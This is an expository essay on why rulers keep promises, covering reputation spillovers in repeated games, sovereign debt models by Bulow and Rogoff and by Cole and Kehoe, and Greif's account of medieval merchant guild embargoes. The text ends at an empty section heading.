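# Whether breaking a promise to one party costs a ruler the trust of others

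## How a broken promise to one party can matter to others

Rulers borrow money, sign treaties, grant privileges to towns and promise their subjects secure property. A private debtor who breaks his word can be taken to court, but usually no court has the power to make a ruler keep his. Economists and political scientists have therefore looked for other reasons why rulers keep promises. Their most common answer is reputation, meaning that a ruler who breaks a promise now will find fewer people willing to deal with him later.

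A ruler has an obvious reason to keep his promises to people he still needs. A king who borrows from the same bankers every spring, for example, will want to repay them in the autumn. It is much less clear what protects a dispensable counterpart, meaning someone to whom the ruler has made a promise but whose future cooperation is worth little or nothing to him. Such a counterpart might be a lender, an ally or a body of subjects. If anything protects them, it is the ruler's fear of how everyone else will respond, and scholars disagree about whether he has much to fear. Some hold that a ruler has a single reputation, which a breach anywhere damages everywhere. Others think that third parties punish a ruler only when somebody organises them to do it. Still others think that reputations are separate, so a king who cheats his bankers can remain fully credible to his allies.

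### Why the bankers' own threat is empty

Suppose a king borrowed 100 from a foreign banking house to fight a war. The war is over, and he will never want another loan from that house. If he repudiates the debt, meaning that he refuses to pay rather than being unable to, he saves 100, and the bankers can respond only by refusing to lend to him again.

Game theorists would analyse the case as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can base each decision on what the others did before. The economist Alexander Wolitzky, in *Lectures 5–6* of a graduate course at MIT (2024), describes such games as his discipline's basic model of long-run relationships. The central idea is that players can reward or punish one another for past actions. David Hume had already described what happens when they can't. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his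 *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he imagines two farmers who care nothing for each other. One has corn that is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working both fields together. But the farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow, and his neighbour can see this, so each works alone and both lose their harvests. If the farmers expect to need each other every year, the one who withholds help this season risks losing help next season, and that may be enough to make him help.

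Whether it is enough depends partly on how much next season matters today. Economists express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a benefit one period away to get its value now. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 30 next year is worth 27 today, and the same benefit in two years is worth 24.3. The discount factor reflects impatience. In *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, a study of the unwritten promises that firms make to workers, Levin (2002) also uses it to reflect any doubt about whether the dealings will continue. By that reasoning, an old king, or one who expects a coup, should have a low discount factor even if he is patient.

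For the king and his bankers, though, the discount factor makes no difference. The bankers can threaten to withhold all future loans, but each of those loans is worth nothing to him. Their total value is therefore zero at any discount factor, so a patient king will default on this house as readily as an impatient one.

In *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1997) give the example of a government that defaults on foreign bankers and then sees a foreign oil company walk out of talks over a drilling lease. They call this a reputation spillover, meaning a change in how third parties deal with someone because of how he treated another counterpart. The oil company lost no money in the default, so its decision to walk out needs another explanation.

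### Learning about the ruler, and agreeing to punish him

A ruler's broken promise might matter to a third party because it reveals something about the ruler. Thomas Hobbes relied on this idea in 1651 in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, where he answers a "fool" who holds that breaking covenants is reasonable whenever it pays. Hobbes replies that a man who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks such breaches reasonable. People who have banded together for their own defence will then admit him only by mistake, and he can't sensibly count on that mistake. They need no grievance of their own and no agreement with one another to shut him out, because they have learned from his breach what kind of ally he would be.

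Game theorists now describe this in terms of a player's type, a hidden and lasting trait that others have to infer from his conduct. In the simplest version, a ruler is one of two types. An ordinary ruler weighs gains against losses each time he decides whether to keep a promise. The other is what Mailath (2007) calls a commitment type, a player who always takes one particular action, which here means keeping every promise. A ruler's reputation is other people's belief about his type, as Wolitzky (2024) defines it in *Lecture 9*.

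Suppose onlookers think there is a 10 percent chance that the king is the type who always keeps promises, and that an ordinary king would repay this debt half the time. If he repays, Bayes' rule puts the chance at about 18 percent. A second repayment, under the same assumption, raises it to about 31 percent. If he repudiates the debt, the chance drops to zero and stays there, because a king who always keeps promises would never do so. In this model, a single breach destroys a reputation that takes many kept promises to build, no matter which party the king broke his promise to.

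The standard version of the model, which Mailath and Samuelson (2015) survey in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, fits the case of the dispensable counterpart well. One long-lived player, here the king, meets a succession of short-lived players who each play once and leave, so none can punish him later. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 why he may still have good reason to treat them well. Suppose that newcomers will deal with the king only if they think he is at least 80 percent likely to perform, and that everyone sees what he does each time. Whenever he performs in front of newcomers who thought it less likely than that, their belief that he is the committed type rises by a factor of at least 1.25. If that belief starts at 10 percent, it can rise this way at most ten times before it would exceed 100 percent. A king who always performs will therefore meet at most ten sceptical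 newcomers, however long he reigns, and if he is patient enough, what he loses on those ten is small compared with what he gains from the rest.

All of this depends on onlookers having some doubt about what the ruler is like. Wolitzky illustrates this with Reinhard Selten's chain-store puzzle, in which a firm faces a known number of possible rivals in turn, one in each market, and can fight each at a loss or give way. If everyone knows for certain that the firm dislikes fighting, it will give way to the last rival, since there is nobody left to impress. It therefore has nothing to gain by fighting the one before, and so on back to the first. But if there is even a small chance that the firm is of a type that always fights, rivals stay out until the last few markets, and the number of those markets is the same whether there are a hundred in all or a thousand. Likewise, onlookers who are already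 certain that the king repays only when it suits him learn nothing when he defaults.

Other parties may react to a broken promise even when it tells them nothing new about the ruler, if they have agreed to do so. Suppose a city's merchants already know the king is unreliable, and have an understanding that anyone who defaults on one of them loses the trade of them all. When he defaults, they all stop trading with him, though their view of his character has not changed. This is collective punishment, the withdrawal of cooperation by parties whom the ruler has not himself cheated, and historians have studied medieval merchant guilds as a means of arranging it. *The Evolution of Norms* reserves the term "social norm" for rules that oblige third parties to punish an offence that did not affect them. Hume's account of promising has a similar element. He writes that whoever makes a promise "subjects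 himself to the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it, and he describes people entering the scheme "by concert", each having made plain to the rest that he has an interest in it.

In Levin's model of firms, a worker under what he calls a bilateral contract stops making an effort only if the firm has cheated him personally, while under a multilateral contract every worker stops as soon as the firm cheats any of them. The workers, the work and the pay could be identical in both cases. Only the workers' expectations of one another differ, and either set of expectations can sustain itself. Cole and Kehoe find the same in their model of government debt, where the parties can behave as if each breach concerned everybody or only the victim. So the fact that a ruler deals with many people over a long time does not settle whether he will lose the others' trust if he cheats one of them.

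When a king defaults and other merchants leave, it can be hard to tell from outside whether they have learned that he is untrustworthy or are carrying out an agreement to boycott him. The difference shows when the breach reveals nothing new about the king, for example because everyone knows that any ruler in his position would have done the same. The merchants then have no reason to leave on the basis of what they have learned, but an agreement may still require them to. A merchant who has learned that the king is a cheat stays away for his own good, but one who is honouring a boycott may be giving up profitable business and needs some reason not to resume trading.

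### A condition for keeping the promise

A simple condition brings these considerations together. It is an aid to exposition and much cruder than the models above. The ruler keeps his promise if

g ≤ s × V

where g is what he gains by breaking it, V is the present value of all his other dealings, and s is the share of V that he loses because other people react.

Suppose the king gains g = 100 by defaulting, his other dealings (with other lenders, allies, traders and taxpayers) bring him 30 every year from next year on, and his discount factor is 0.9. The present value of those dealings is 27 + 24.3 + 21.87 + ..., or 30 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 270. If s is the share of that value he would lose by defaulting, he repays only if s × 270 is at least 100, so s must be at least about 0.37. He does better to default if the people who turn away from him account for a third of the value of his other dealings,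 and to repay if they account for two fifths.

For s to reach 0.37, other people have to hear of the breach, think it bears on them, and be able and willing to act on it. Suppose that those who hear of it account for 80 percent of V, that 60 percent of those (again by value) think it bears on them, and that 70 percent of those withdraw. None of these figures looks low, but their product is 0.336, which is below 0.37, so the bankers don't get their money.

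In theory, news of the breach is the least demanding of these requirements. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) constructs an example in which people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even though each knows only what has happened to him. In Levin's model, by contrast, every worker sees how the firm treats every other. Levin adds that each must also see a breach against a colleague as a threat to his own prospects, and a firm can discourage workers from seeing it that way. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, Microsoft employed thousands of long-serving "permatemps", gave them orange badges where regular staff had blue ones, and kept them out of the company picnic and social clubs. Levin regards policies of this kind as the opposite of a multilateral contract. Others must also act on the news, but a trader with no other market may go on selling to a king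 he distrusts.

The condition leaves out the fact that a king who expects to lose all his other dealings anyway might as well cheat those people too. If doing so gained him another 150, he would compare 250 from cheating everyone with 270 from keeping faith, and would still narrowly keep faith. If it gained him another 200, he would cheat everyone. Levin's inequality for the multilateral contract accounts for this by requiring the future surplus from the whole workforce to cover the total present cost of all the workers' effort.

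Now let V shrink while the debt stays at 100.

| Other dealings, per year | Discount factor | V | Smallest s at which the king pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 270 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 180 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 108 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 90 | none |
| 30 | 0.8 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 90 | none |

Once V falls below 100, the king defaults even if everyone else he deals with abandons him. The bankers are the same in the fourth row as in the top row. The king could always do without them, and they were protected only because he needed other people.

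V also depends on how often the dealings occur. In his *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, given in Glasgow in the 1760s, Adam Smith said that a dealer who makes twenty contracts a day is scrupulous because even appearing to cheat would lose him more than cheating could gain. Nations make treaties with one another only "twice or thrice in a century", he said, and may gain more by one fraud than they lose by a bad reputation. If the king receives the same average of 30 a year, but as a single bargain worth 990 every 33 years, V drops from 270 to about 32 with a discount factor of 0.9. Smith added that France had had a bad name in Britain since the reign of Louis XIV and had never suffered for it. He offered no evidence for this, but low values of s and V would produce such a case.

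Hobbes's fool asks about an extreme case, a breach whose rewards would let a man disregard the power of everybody else, as when someone seizes a kingdom. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same. But his main argument assumes that no man can defend himself without confederates or, in the terms used here, that V is always large. It gives a ruler much less reason to keep his promises to his people if he already has that power and can hold it without anyone's help.

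## The view that a government has one reputation

The king's bankers could not threaten to refuse him another loan because he would never want one. Most governments want to borrow again, and in 1981 the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz used this to explain why states repay foreign debts that no court can collect. As Cole and Kehoe summarise the argument, a government repays because a default would damage its reputation with lenders and make it harder to borrow later. On this account, lenders can protect themselves because the government will need more loans from them.

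Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, replied that a government may not need lenders. A government that refuses to pay still has the money. If it can put that money in a foreign bank at the market rate of interest, it can draw on its savings whenever it would otherwise have borrowed. Even a government that runs short of money every other year could then do without lenders.

### Living on the money owed

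Cole and Kehoe formalize the objection in a small model. A government has a project that costs 1 and yields A one period later. It can start the project only every second period, and it begins with nothing, so it has to borrow. The government and its lenders have the same discount factor β, and competition among lenders brings the repayment on a loan of 1 down to ρ = 1/β, which just compensates them for waiting.

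When β = 0.9 and A = 1.5, the government must repay 1.11 on each loan, and it keeps 0.39 every second period if it always repays. If it instead defaults on the first loan, it has the whole 1.5. It can deposit 0.90, which will grow to 1 by the next period and pay for the next project, and consume the other 0.60. It can do the same each time the project pays out.

| Period | Government that repays | Government that defaults in period 1 |
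|---|---|---|
| 0 | borrows 1 and invests it | borrows 1 and invests it |
| 1 | receives 1.50, repays 1.11, keeps 0.39 | receives 1.50, saves 0.90, keeps 0.60 |
| 2 | borrows 1 and invests it | withdraws 1 and invests it |
| 3 | receives 1.50, repays 1.11, keeps 0.39 | receives 1.50, saves 0.90, keeps 0.60 |

The defaulter is better off by 0.211 every second period for ever. The present value of that stream is 0.211 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.11, exactly the debt it refused to pay, so it loses nothing by giving up its access to credit. Greater patience does not change this, because A − 1/ρ exceeds A − ρ at every discount factor below 1.

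Making the loans smaller would not help either. Whatever the pattern of borrowing, the present value of the debt peaks in some period. From then on the government pays its lenders more, on balance, than it gets from them, so it does better to stop paying and bank the money. Cole and Kehoe prove that lenders, who can foresee this, lend nothing in equilibrium.

A government might still want lenders as insurers, who would accept a smaller repayment after a bad harvest. In the working-paper version of *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) assume that a government that defaults can buy insurance elsewhere if it pays in advance. For example, it can buy a contract that pays out when the price of its main export falls. They prove that under any lending arrangement that rests only on a reputation for repayment, the government will at some point be better off if it stops repaying and spends part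 of the money on such contracts.

All this assumes that foreign banks will accept a defaulter's deposits and repay them. Cole and Kehoe call such banks "Swiss bankers". Cole and Kehoe (1994) point out in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits* that a government in Eaton and Gersovitz's model had no safe way to save after a default. A government with recurring needs would then be harmed by losing its lenders. Bulow and Rogoff thought it unrealistic to suppose that a defaulter could hold no assets abroad, since courts in the investors' own countries would enforce its contracts there.

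Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders must rely on direct sanctions, such as obstructing a defaulter's trade or seizing its foreign assets. In their account, a government can never owe more than the expected present value of the penalties its lenders can impose. The historical record makes it hard to believe that sanctions are the whole explanation. Cole and Kehoe, drawing on work by the economist William English, note that creditor states sometimes used force to collect debts in the nineteenth century, but that there is little evidence of it in the twentieth. If defaulters can save and sanctions are weak, it is hard to explain why anyone lends to governments.

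### One type behind every contract

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, look outside lending to explain why governments repay their debts. Governments also make promises to workers, investors and allies. All of these parties may think there is a small chance that the government is honest, meaning that it suffers a large loss of utility whenever it breaks any contract. Otherwise, the government is ordinary and keeps a contract only when it benefits from doing so.

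An honest government would never default, so when an ordinary one defaults on its bankers, its workers learn that it is not honest. They have lost no wages, but they now know that the government will cheat them when it next benefits from doing so. The same is true for the bankers if the government cheats its workers. An ordinary government that breaks either contract therefore loses its reputation with both groups, so it might as well break both at once.

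Cole and Kehoe show that an additional relationship does not always make default less attractive. Suppose a second group of bankers, in another country, finances an identical project, and neither group will lend again if the government defaults on either. By defaulting on both, the government loses twice as much credit but also escapes twice as much debt. In the example, it would gain 2.22 and lose two sources of credit that are each worth nothing to a government that can save. The bankers are therefore no safer than before, even though defaulting on one group ends lending from both.

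This can happen even when the other relationship isn't a loan. In their 1994 paper, Cole and Kehoe consider two countries that draw oil from the same field. If either pumps fast, some of the oil is lost, so both gain by pumping slowly. Suppose only two barrels remain, and fast pumping wastes a tenth of what is left. If both countries pump slowly, each gets one barrel. If only one pumps fast, it gets two thirds of the remaining 1.8 barrels, or 1.2. Both will therefore pump fast at the end. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so they never cooperate. A government's good name with its oil partner will be worthless by a known date, so its bankers can't rely on its fear of losing that name to make it repay them.

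Cole and Kehoe say that such relationships have transient benefits. The bankers in their model need the government to have a relationship with lasting benefits, one that it will always have reason to preserve.

### How much debt the workers can secure

Their example is a labour relationship. In every period N workers each produce A for the government, which promises to pay each a wage of ω once the work is done. A worker could earn ω elsewhere, so he will not work for a government he expects to cheat him. Suppose that if the government breaks its word to either bankers or workers, neither group ever deals with it again.

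By cheating everyone, the government keeps ρ that it owes the bankers and ωN that it owes the workers. It then loses A − ω on each worker in every later period. It keeps its promises if

ρ + ωN ≤ β(A − ω)N / (1 − β)

which is the condition in Cole and Kehoe's paper. Subtracting ωN from both sides gives

ρ ≤ N(βA − ω) / (1 − β).

The right-hand side is the slack in the labour relationship, meaning the amount by which its future value exceeds the gain from cheating in it.

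With β = 0.9, A = 1.5 and ω = 1.2, a single worker brings in 0.3 a period after wages, which has a present value of 2.7 from the next period on. The government could gain 1.2 by withholding his wage. That leaves slack of 1.5, which is more than the 1.11 it owes the bankers, so it pays them too. If ω is 1.35, the worker brings in 0.15 a period, with a present value of 1.35, exactly equal to his wage. The government then has just enough reason to pay the worker, but no slack to make it pay the bankers. Hiring a thousand workers on these terms would make no difference, because each adds no slack.

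| Wage ω | Future value of one worker | Slack per worker | Workers needed to secure a debt of 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 2.70 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 1.30 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 1.34 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 12 |
| 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 | no number is enough |

Bankers can also adjust the size of the loan. With one worker at a wage of 1.25, the government would repay anything up to 1.0, so bankers could safely lend it 0.9.

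So a spillover lets a government use slack from one relationship to secure another, but it can't create slack. A dispensable lender is safe only to the extent that the government's dealings with someone else are worth more than is needed to protect that other person. The total value of the government's other relationships is a poor measure of the lender's safety, since much of that value may already be committed. In the last row of the table, the bankers get nothing even though the worker is worth more to the government than the whole debt.

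Slack can also disappear quickly. If a worker at a wage of 1.2 produced 1.4 instead of 1.5, a fall of 7 percent, slack would drop from 1.5 to 0.6 and the government would default on a debt of 1.11. If he still produced 1.5 but the discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.8, there would be no slack left. In both cases the bankers would have done nothing differently, and might not know what had changed.

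Cole and Kehoe use the workers to represent anyone who commits effort or money before the government decides how to treat them. An oil company that drills a well trusts the government not to raise its taxes afterwards, and so does a family that opens a tortilla shop. A wage of 1.2 out of a product of 1.5 then represents a promise to tax investors at 20 percent, and a wage of 1.35 a promise to tax them at 10 percent. The government that promises the lower tax gains more by breaking its promise and loses less if investors leave. In the example, the threat of losing investors is only just enough to make it keep that promise, so the same threat can't also make it repay its foreign debts.

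Cole and Kehoe extend the same reasoning to alliances. A country makes a sacrifice to help an attacked ally in the hope of help later, much as a government pays today's wage to have workers tomorrow. They suggest that the United States might keep a fishing treaty with Canada that had become a burden, partly because breaking it could make the Japanese doubt a defence pact.

### How little doubt is enough

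The calculation above assumes that bankers and workers treat a breach against one as a breach against both. If each group responded only to breaches against itself, the government would pay its workers and default on its bankers. Cole and Kehoe introduce the honest type to rule this out.

In the model, all dealings end at a known date, as in the chain-store puzzle. In the last period, an ordinary government pays nobody. A worker who produces 1.5 and could earn 1.2 elsewhere will therefore work in that period only if he thinks the government is at least 80 percent likely to be honest. At any lower probability, a wage high enough to make up for the risk would exceed what he produces. One period earlier, he needs a probability of only 64 percent, because an ordinary government may pay him then to appear honest. Each further step back multiplies the required probability by 0.8.

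If workers think there is a 1 percent chance that the government is honest, even an ordinary government will pay them without fail until about 20 periods before the end. If they think the chance is 0.1 percent, it will do so until about 30 periods before the end. A chance ten times smaller means only about ten fewer periods of reliable payment, which hardly matters if the relationship lasts for hundreds.

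The bankers need somewhat more. The government repays them only while enough profitable labour still lies ahead, and Cole and Kehoe require that

ρ < N(βA − ω)(1 − β^j) / (1 − β)

where j counts the extra periods. With one worker at a wage of 1.2, j is 13. If the chance of honesty is 1 percent, an ordinary government therefore repays in full until about 33 periods before the end. As j grows, β^j shrinks towards zero and the right-hand side approaches the slack in the simpler version, so the two calculations agree for a government with a long future.

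Cole and Kehoe's argument requires only that people be slightly unsure why a government has been behaving well. An ordinary government can then exploit that doubt by acting as one with a strong aversion to breaking contracts would. Cole and Kehoe don't claim that such governments are common, or even that any exist.

Bulow and Rogoff had considered a similar case, in which a country's default on foreign debt would set off a costly trade war. They agreed that the threat might support some lending, but they treated the trade war as one more penalty and held that the country could borrow only as much as the penalty would cost it. Cole and Kehoe's condition is similar, since it also limits the debt to what the borrower would lose elsewhere. The two pairs disagree about why the loss would occur. Cole and Kehoe point out that the trade-war story doesn't explain why trading partners should care about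 a default. A worker who discovers that his employer is dishonest, by contrast, has his own reason to leave.

### Peru, rival firms and a large employer

Cole and Kehoe's main historical example is Peru under Alan García, who became president in 1985 when the country was heavily in debt. He immediately limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 percent of exports. He also revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies and eventually nationalised one of them. Capital flight accelerated during the same period, and in 1987 García announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies.

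Cole and Kehoe are interested in the timing of the capital flight because García's measures had left the government with more money. An investor who looked only at its finances might have felt safer, since the government had less need to seize anything else. Cole and Kehoe infer that investors had lowered their opinion of García's respect for contracts and property, and that his plan for the banks proved them right.

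Peru illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. García acted against the oil companies as well as the bankers, so investors could have judged him by the oil contracts alone and ignored the debt. They might also have left because they expected his economic policies to fail. Only a comparison of many governments could show whether those that default are also more likely to expropriate.

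Economists have applied the same reasoning to private firms. In 1990 Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied companies that compete in several markets and would like to keep prices high in all of them. As Cole and Kehoe's 1994 paper summarises the result, adding a second market identical to the first does not expand the range of prices the firms can sustain, just as a second group of bankers does not help the first, but adding a different market may.

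Suppose a firm could gain 10 by undercutting its rival in one market, but would lose 14 in future profits in the price war that followed. In a second market it could also gain 10 but would lose only 7. If the firms treat the markets separately, they can keep prices high only in the first. If undercutting in either market leads to a price war in both, the firm compares a gain of 20 from undercutting in both with a loss of 21, and holds back. Linking two markets of the second kind would not work, because the firm would gain 20 and lose only 14. Cole and Kehoe note that rival firms can collude in a single market if they are patient enough, whereas a government that can save will default on isolated lenders however patient it is.

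Levin's employer with a multilateral contract is in a similar position, since it weighs its whole workforce at once. It can therefore keep its promise to a worker whose future work alone would not justify the cost, provided that other workers are worth more to it than it has promised them. If every worker is the same and none is worth what the employer has promised him, it gains nothing by covering them all with one contract.

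### Reputations that recover

In Cole and Kehoe's models, nobody ever again trusts a government that has broken a contract. But real governments default and later return to the bond market. Amador and Phelan's *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (2021) accounts for this by allowing the government's type to change. Power alternates between a committed type that cannot default and an opportunistic type that can, and lenders cannot see which is in charge. A default shows that the opportunistic type is in power, but the longer the country goes without another, the more likely lenders think it is that a committed government has taken over. They pay more for the country's bonds and lend it more until it reaches what Amador and Phelan call its graduation date, after which its reputation is as high as it can go.

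Amador and Phelan's *Reputation and Partial Default* (2021) works through an example in which a government can also cancel just part of its debt. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that a committed government replaces an opportunistic one, and a 2 percent chance of the reverse. A country starting with no debt and no reputation graduates after about 31 years without a default. If it cancels three quarters of its debt along the way, the interest rate on its new bonds rises more than if it cancels one quarter. Amador and Phelan set out to explain this pattern, which Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch had found in data on actual defaults.

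In their explanation, an opportunistic government consumes the same amount before graduation whether or not it has just defaulted, because the damage to its reputation exactly offsets the benefit of shedding its debt. It is therefore indifferent between paying and defaulting, and it defaults at random times. So a fall in its bond prices after a default shows that lenders think worse of it, but doesn't show that the government regrets defaulting.

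Amador and Phelan consider only lenders, but the recovery of trust also matters for Cole and Kehoe's workers. With one worker at a wage of 1.2, the government gains 2.31 by cheating him and the bankers together, and loses 2.70 if nobody ever works for it again. If workers came back after ten periods, it would lose only 1.76 and would cheat; they would have to stay away for nineteen periods to deter it. It may be reasonable for them to return sooner if they have grounds to think the government has changed, but the prospect of their return makes the bankers less safe.

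### An honest type that honours everything

Cole and Kehoe's result depends heavily on their definition of honesty. Their honest government hates to cheat either bankers or workers, and workers can learn from a default only because the two dislikes always occur together. Cole and Kehoe assume this link, but a ruler might be scrupulous towards his own people and have no qualms about defaulting on foreign bankers. They concede in their 1994 paper that if workers thought this likely enough, they would go on working after a default, and an ordinary government would then have no reason to pay its bankers.

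## The view that others must be organised to punish

In Cole and Kehoe's model, a government's default on its bankers changes workers' opinion of it, so they abandon it too. In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published a model in which cheating changes nobody's opinion, because the foreign merchants in a medieval trading city all know already that the ruler will cheat whenever he gains by it. He keeps his promises only if the merchants have an organisation, a guild, that can make them all stop trading with him. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, restates the model and compares it with the historical record.

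### A merchant the ruler can do without

Medieval rulers promised foreign merchants protection and taxed their trade in return. The merchants needed that protection. Around 1241, in the English town of Boston, a trader from Flanders complained that an Englishman had not repaid a loan, and a crowd of English merchants beat and robbed the Fleming and his countrymen. But protection cost money, and once the merchants had arrived, a ruler could gain by taking the tax and leaving some of them unprotected, or by seizing their goods himself.

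Some invented figures show the problem. Each year n merchants visit the city, and each sells his goods for 200 − n, because prices fall as more merchants arrive. Total trade is n × (200 − n), which peaks at 10,000 when 100 merchants come. The ruler takes 12 percent of it in tax and spends 10 percent on protection. The merchants' own costs are 80 percent, leaving them 8 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9, an income of 1 a year from next year on is worth 9 today.

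With 100 merchants, the ruler makes a net 200 a year. If he leaves one merchant unprotected, he saves 10. That merchant loses his goods and never comes back, but prices rise slightly, and the other 99 merchants each sell their goods for 101. The total value of trade falls only from 10,000 to 9,999. The ruler loses 0.02 a year, which has a present value of 0.18. This is less than the 10 he saves, so he cheats the merchant.

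When fewer merchants come, each one's threat to stay away carries more weight.

| Merchants trading | Price of each one's goods | Ruler's saving from cheating one | Present value to the ruler of that merchant's future trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 18.0 | 29.0 |
| 40 | 160 | 16.0 | 21.8 |
| 62 | 138 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
| 63 | 137 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| 80 | 120 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

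As long as no more than 62 merchants come, each can protect himself by threatening to leave. At 100, that threat no longer protects any one of them, even though the future trade of all 100 is worth 1,800 to the ruler. In the model itself, each merchant is a vanishingly small part of the whole, and Greif shows that no discount factor is high enough to protect him when trade is at its peak. At that point, a very small fall in the number of merchants doesn't reduce total trade, so the ruler loses nothing if a merchant he has cheated leaves.

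The ruler suffers from this too. Merchants who foresee how he will behave stay at home, so he nets 171 a year from 62 merchants instead of 200 from 100. He would therefore benefit if the merchants could punish him. Greif uses this to explain why powerful rulers let foreign merchants organise, hold their own courts and elect their own consuls.

### Why news alone is not enough

Even without a guild, some people will hear that the ruler has cheated a merchant. Suppose six of the victim's partners and relatives stay away with him. Total trade falls to 9,951 and the ruler loses 8.8 in present value, which is still less than the 10 he saved. If one more stayed away, he would lose 11.5, so he would not cheat. But if 10,000 smaller merchants shared the same total trade, 75 of them would have to stay away before he had reason not to cheat one. Greif's general result is that the ruler will still cheat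 when trade is at its peak if the number who hear of an abuse is at most some fixed multiple, however large, of the number abused.

Now suppose that all 100 merchants hear the news and leave. The ruler would have no trade left. As many as 62 merchants could then return safely, because each would again be worth more to him than the cost of protecting him. Each would also make 11 a year instead of 8, because fewer merchants would be in the city. Greif calls it a paradox that a ruler who abuses some merchants becomes better able to keep his promises to the rest.

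A ruler who foresees that merchants will return can cheat on a large scale. If he leaves 38 merchants unprotected, he saves 380. The other 62 go on trading, and his income falls from 200 to 171 a year, a loss with a present value of 260, which is less than he saved. A boycott this weak doesn't protect merchants who are cheated in large numbers, though it would still protect a merchant cheated alone, because the ruler would then save 10 and lose 260.

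### Calling a boycott and keeping it

Merchants in distant towns often could not tell whether a ruler had broken an agreement, or whether others would treat it as broken. Guild officials could look into a complaint and announce an embargo that everyone would hear of. If all 100 merchants obey, the ruler loses 1,800, whereas he could save only 1,000 by cheating every one of them. In general, he protects them all if

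c ≤ (τ − c) × δ / (1 − δ)

where c is the share of trade he spends on protection, τ is the tax rate and δ is his discount factor. In the example, 0.10 is less than 0.18. The number of merchants does not appear in the condition, because the ruler now has to consider what he earns from the average merchant, which is 2 a year, when before he had only to consider the 0.02 he would lose if one of them left.

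In theory, announcing an embargo might be enough to keep merchants away. If everyone expects the embargo to last no matter what the ruler does, he expects no trade next year and has no reason to protect a merchant who comes this year. Merchants know this, so they stay at home. Greif doubts that people would behave like this, since it requires a ruler who is desperate for trade to cheat the people who offer it.

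He therefore thinks that a guild needed to punish members who broke an embargo. In the example, a merchant who returned to the city alone could sell his goods for 199 and make about 16 a year. The merchant would stay away if his guild could take something worth more than that from him. Many guilds could, because only their members had the right to sell retail in their home town, and a member who was expelled lost that income. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a man of Ypres or Douai who defied the guild's decisions could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants.

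### Embargoes from Sicily to Bruges

Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, a 10 percent tariff, although Islamic law specified 5 percent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he withdrew the increase. The case shows that a boycott could work, but it is weak evidence of how traders would respond if a ruler wronged a single merchant whose trade he could do without, because this increase gave every trader a grievance of his own.

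The case of Tabriz, a city on the route to the Persian Gulf, is closer to the model. Its ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa forbade all its merchants to trade there. One of them, Tommaso Gentile, fell ill in the Pamir mountains in 1343 on his way to China and went home through Tabriz, the shortest route. His father had to justify the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted him because he had carried no merchandise. In 1344 the ruler promised to repay everything he had taken, and the Genoese returned. But he broke his promise to protect them, and they lost goods worth 200,000 lire and in many cases their lives. A later ruler invited the Italians back but could not give them the guarantees they wanted, and they stayed away.

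An embargo deters this kind of robbery less effectively than it deters neglect. In the example, a ruler who seized the goods of all 100 merchants would gain close to 10,000 and lose 1,800. The threat of a complete boycott could stop him from robbing one merchant or a dozen, but not all 100.

The German merchants in Bruges had a local association, the Kontor, which admitted any German merchant who came to the city. In 1280, after repeated mistreatment, the Germans moved their business to Aardenburg together with most other foreign merchants, and they returned two years later under a new agreement. The authorities in Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored the agreement with the Germans. Greif argues that this happened because the Kontor had power only over Germans who were in Bruges and could not stop other Germans from coming to trade while its members stayed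 away.

The German towns acquired that power elsewhere. In 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, a group of towns cut off exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. A famine followed, and the Norwegians made amends. Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns excluded its merchants from every Kontor. The Germans left Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, without the other foreigners, and this time the authorities kept the agreement for decades.

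The next dispute was about compensation for losses that German merchants had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, held its first general assembly and took control of the Bruges Kontor. In 1358 it declared an embargo and threatened any town or merchant who broke it with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, but Cologne refused them, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. The new privileges were so detailed that neither side could easily reinterpret them.

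The years after 1282 provide the most useful evidence on whether a breach against one party matters to others. The Italians and Spaniards had joined the first boycott, and they could see that Bruges then broke its word to the Germans. Greif mentions no further withdrawal on the Germans' behalf. Bruges was treating the Italians and Spaniards well, and no organisation obliged them to act for anyone else. The Germans got better treatment only once they could organise a boycott of their own.

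An organisation is not always necessary. Greif notes that each of the large Italian cities accounted for enough trade to make its merchants' departure costly, whereas most German towns were too small to matter in a centre such as Bruges until they joined together.

### Compensation in place of penalties

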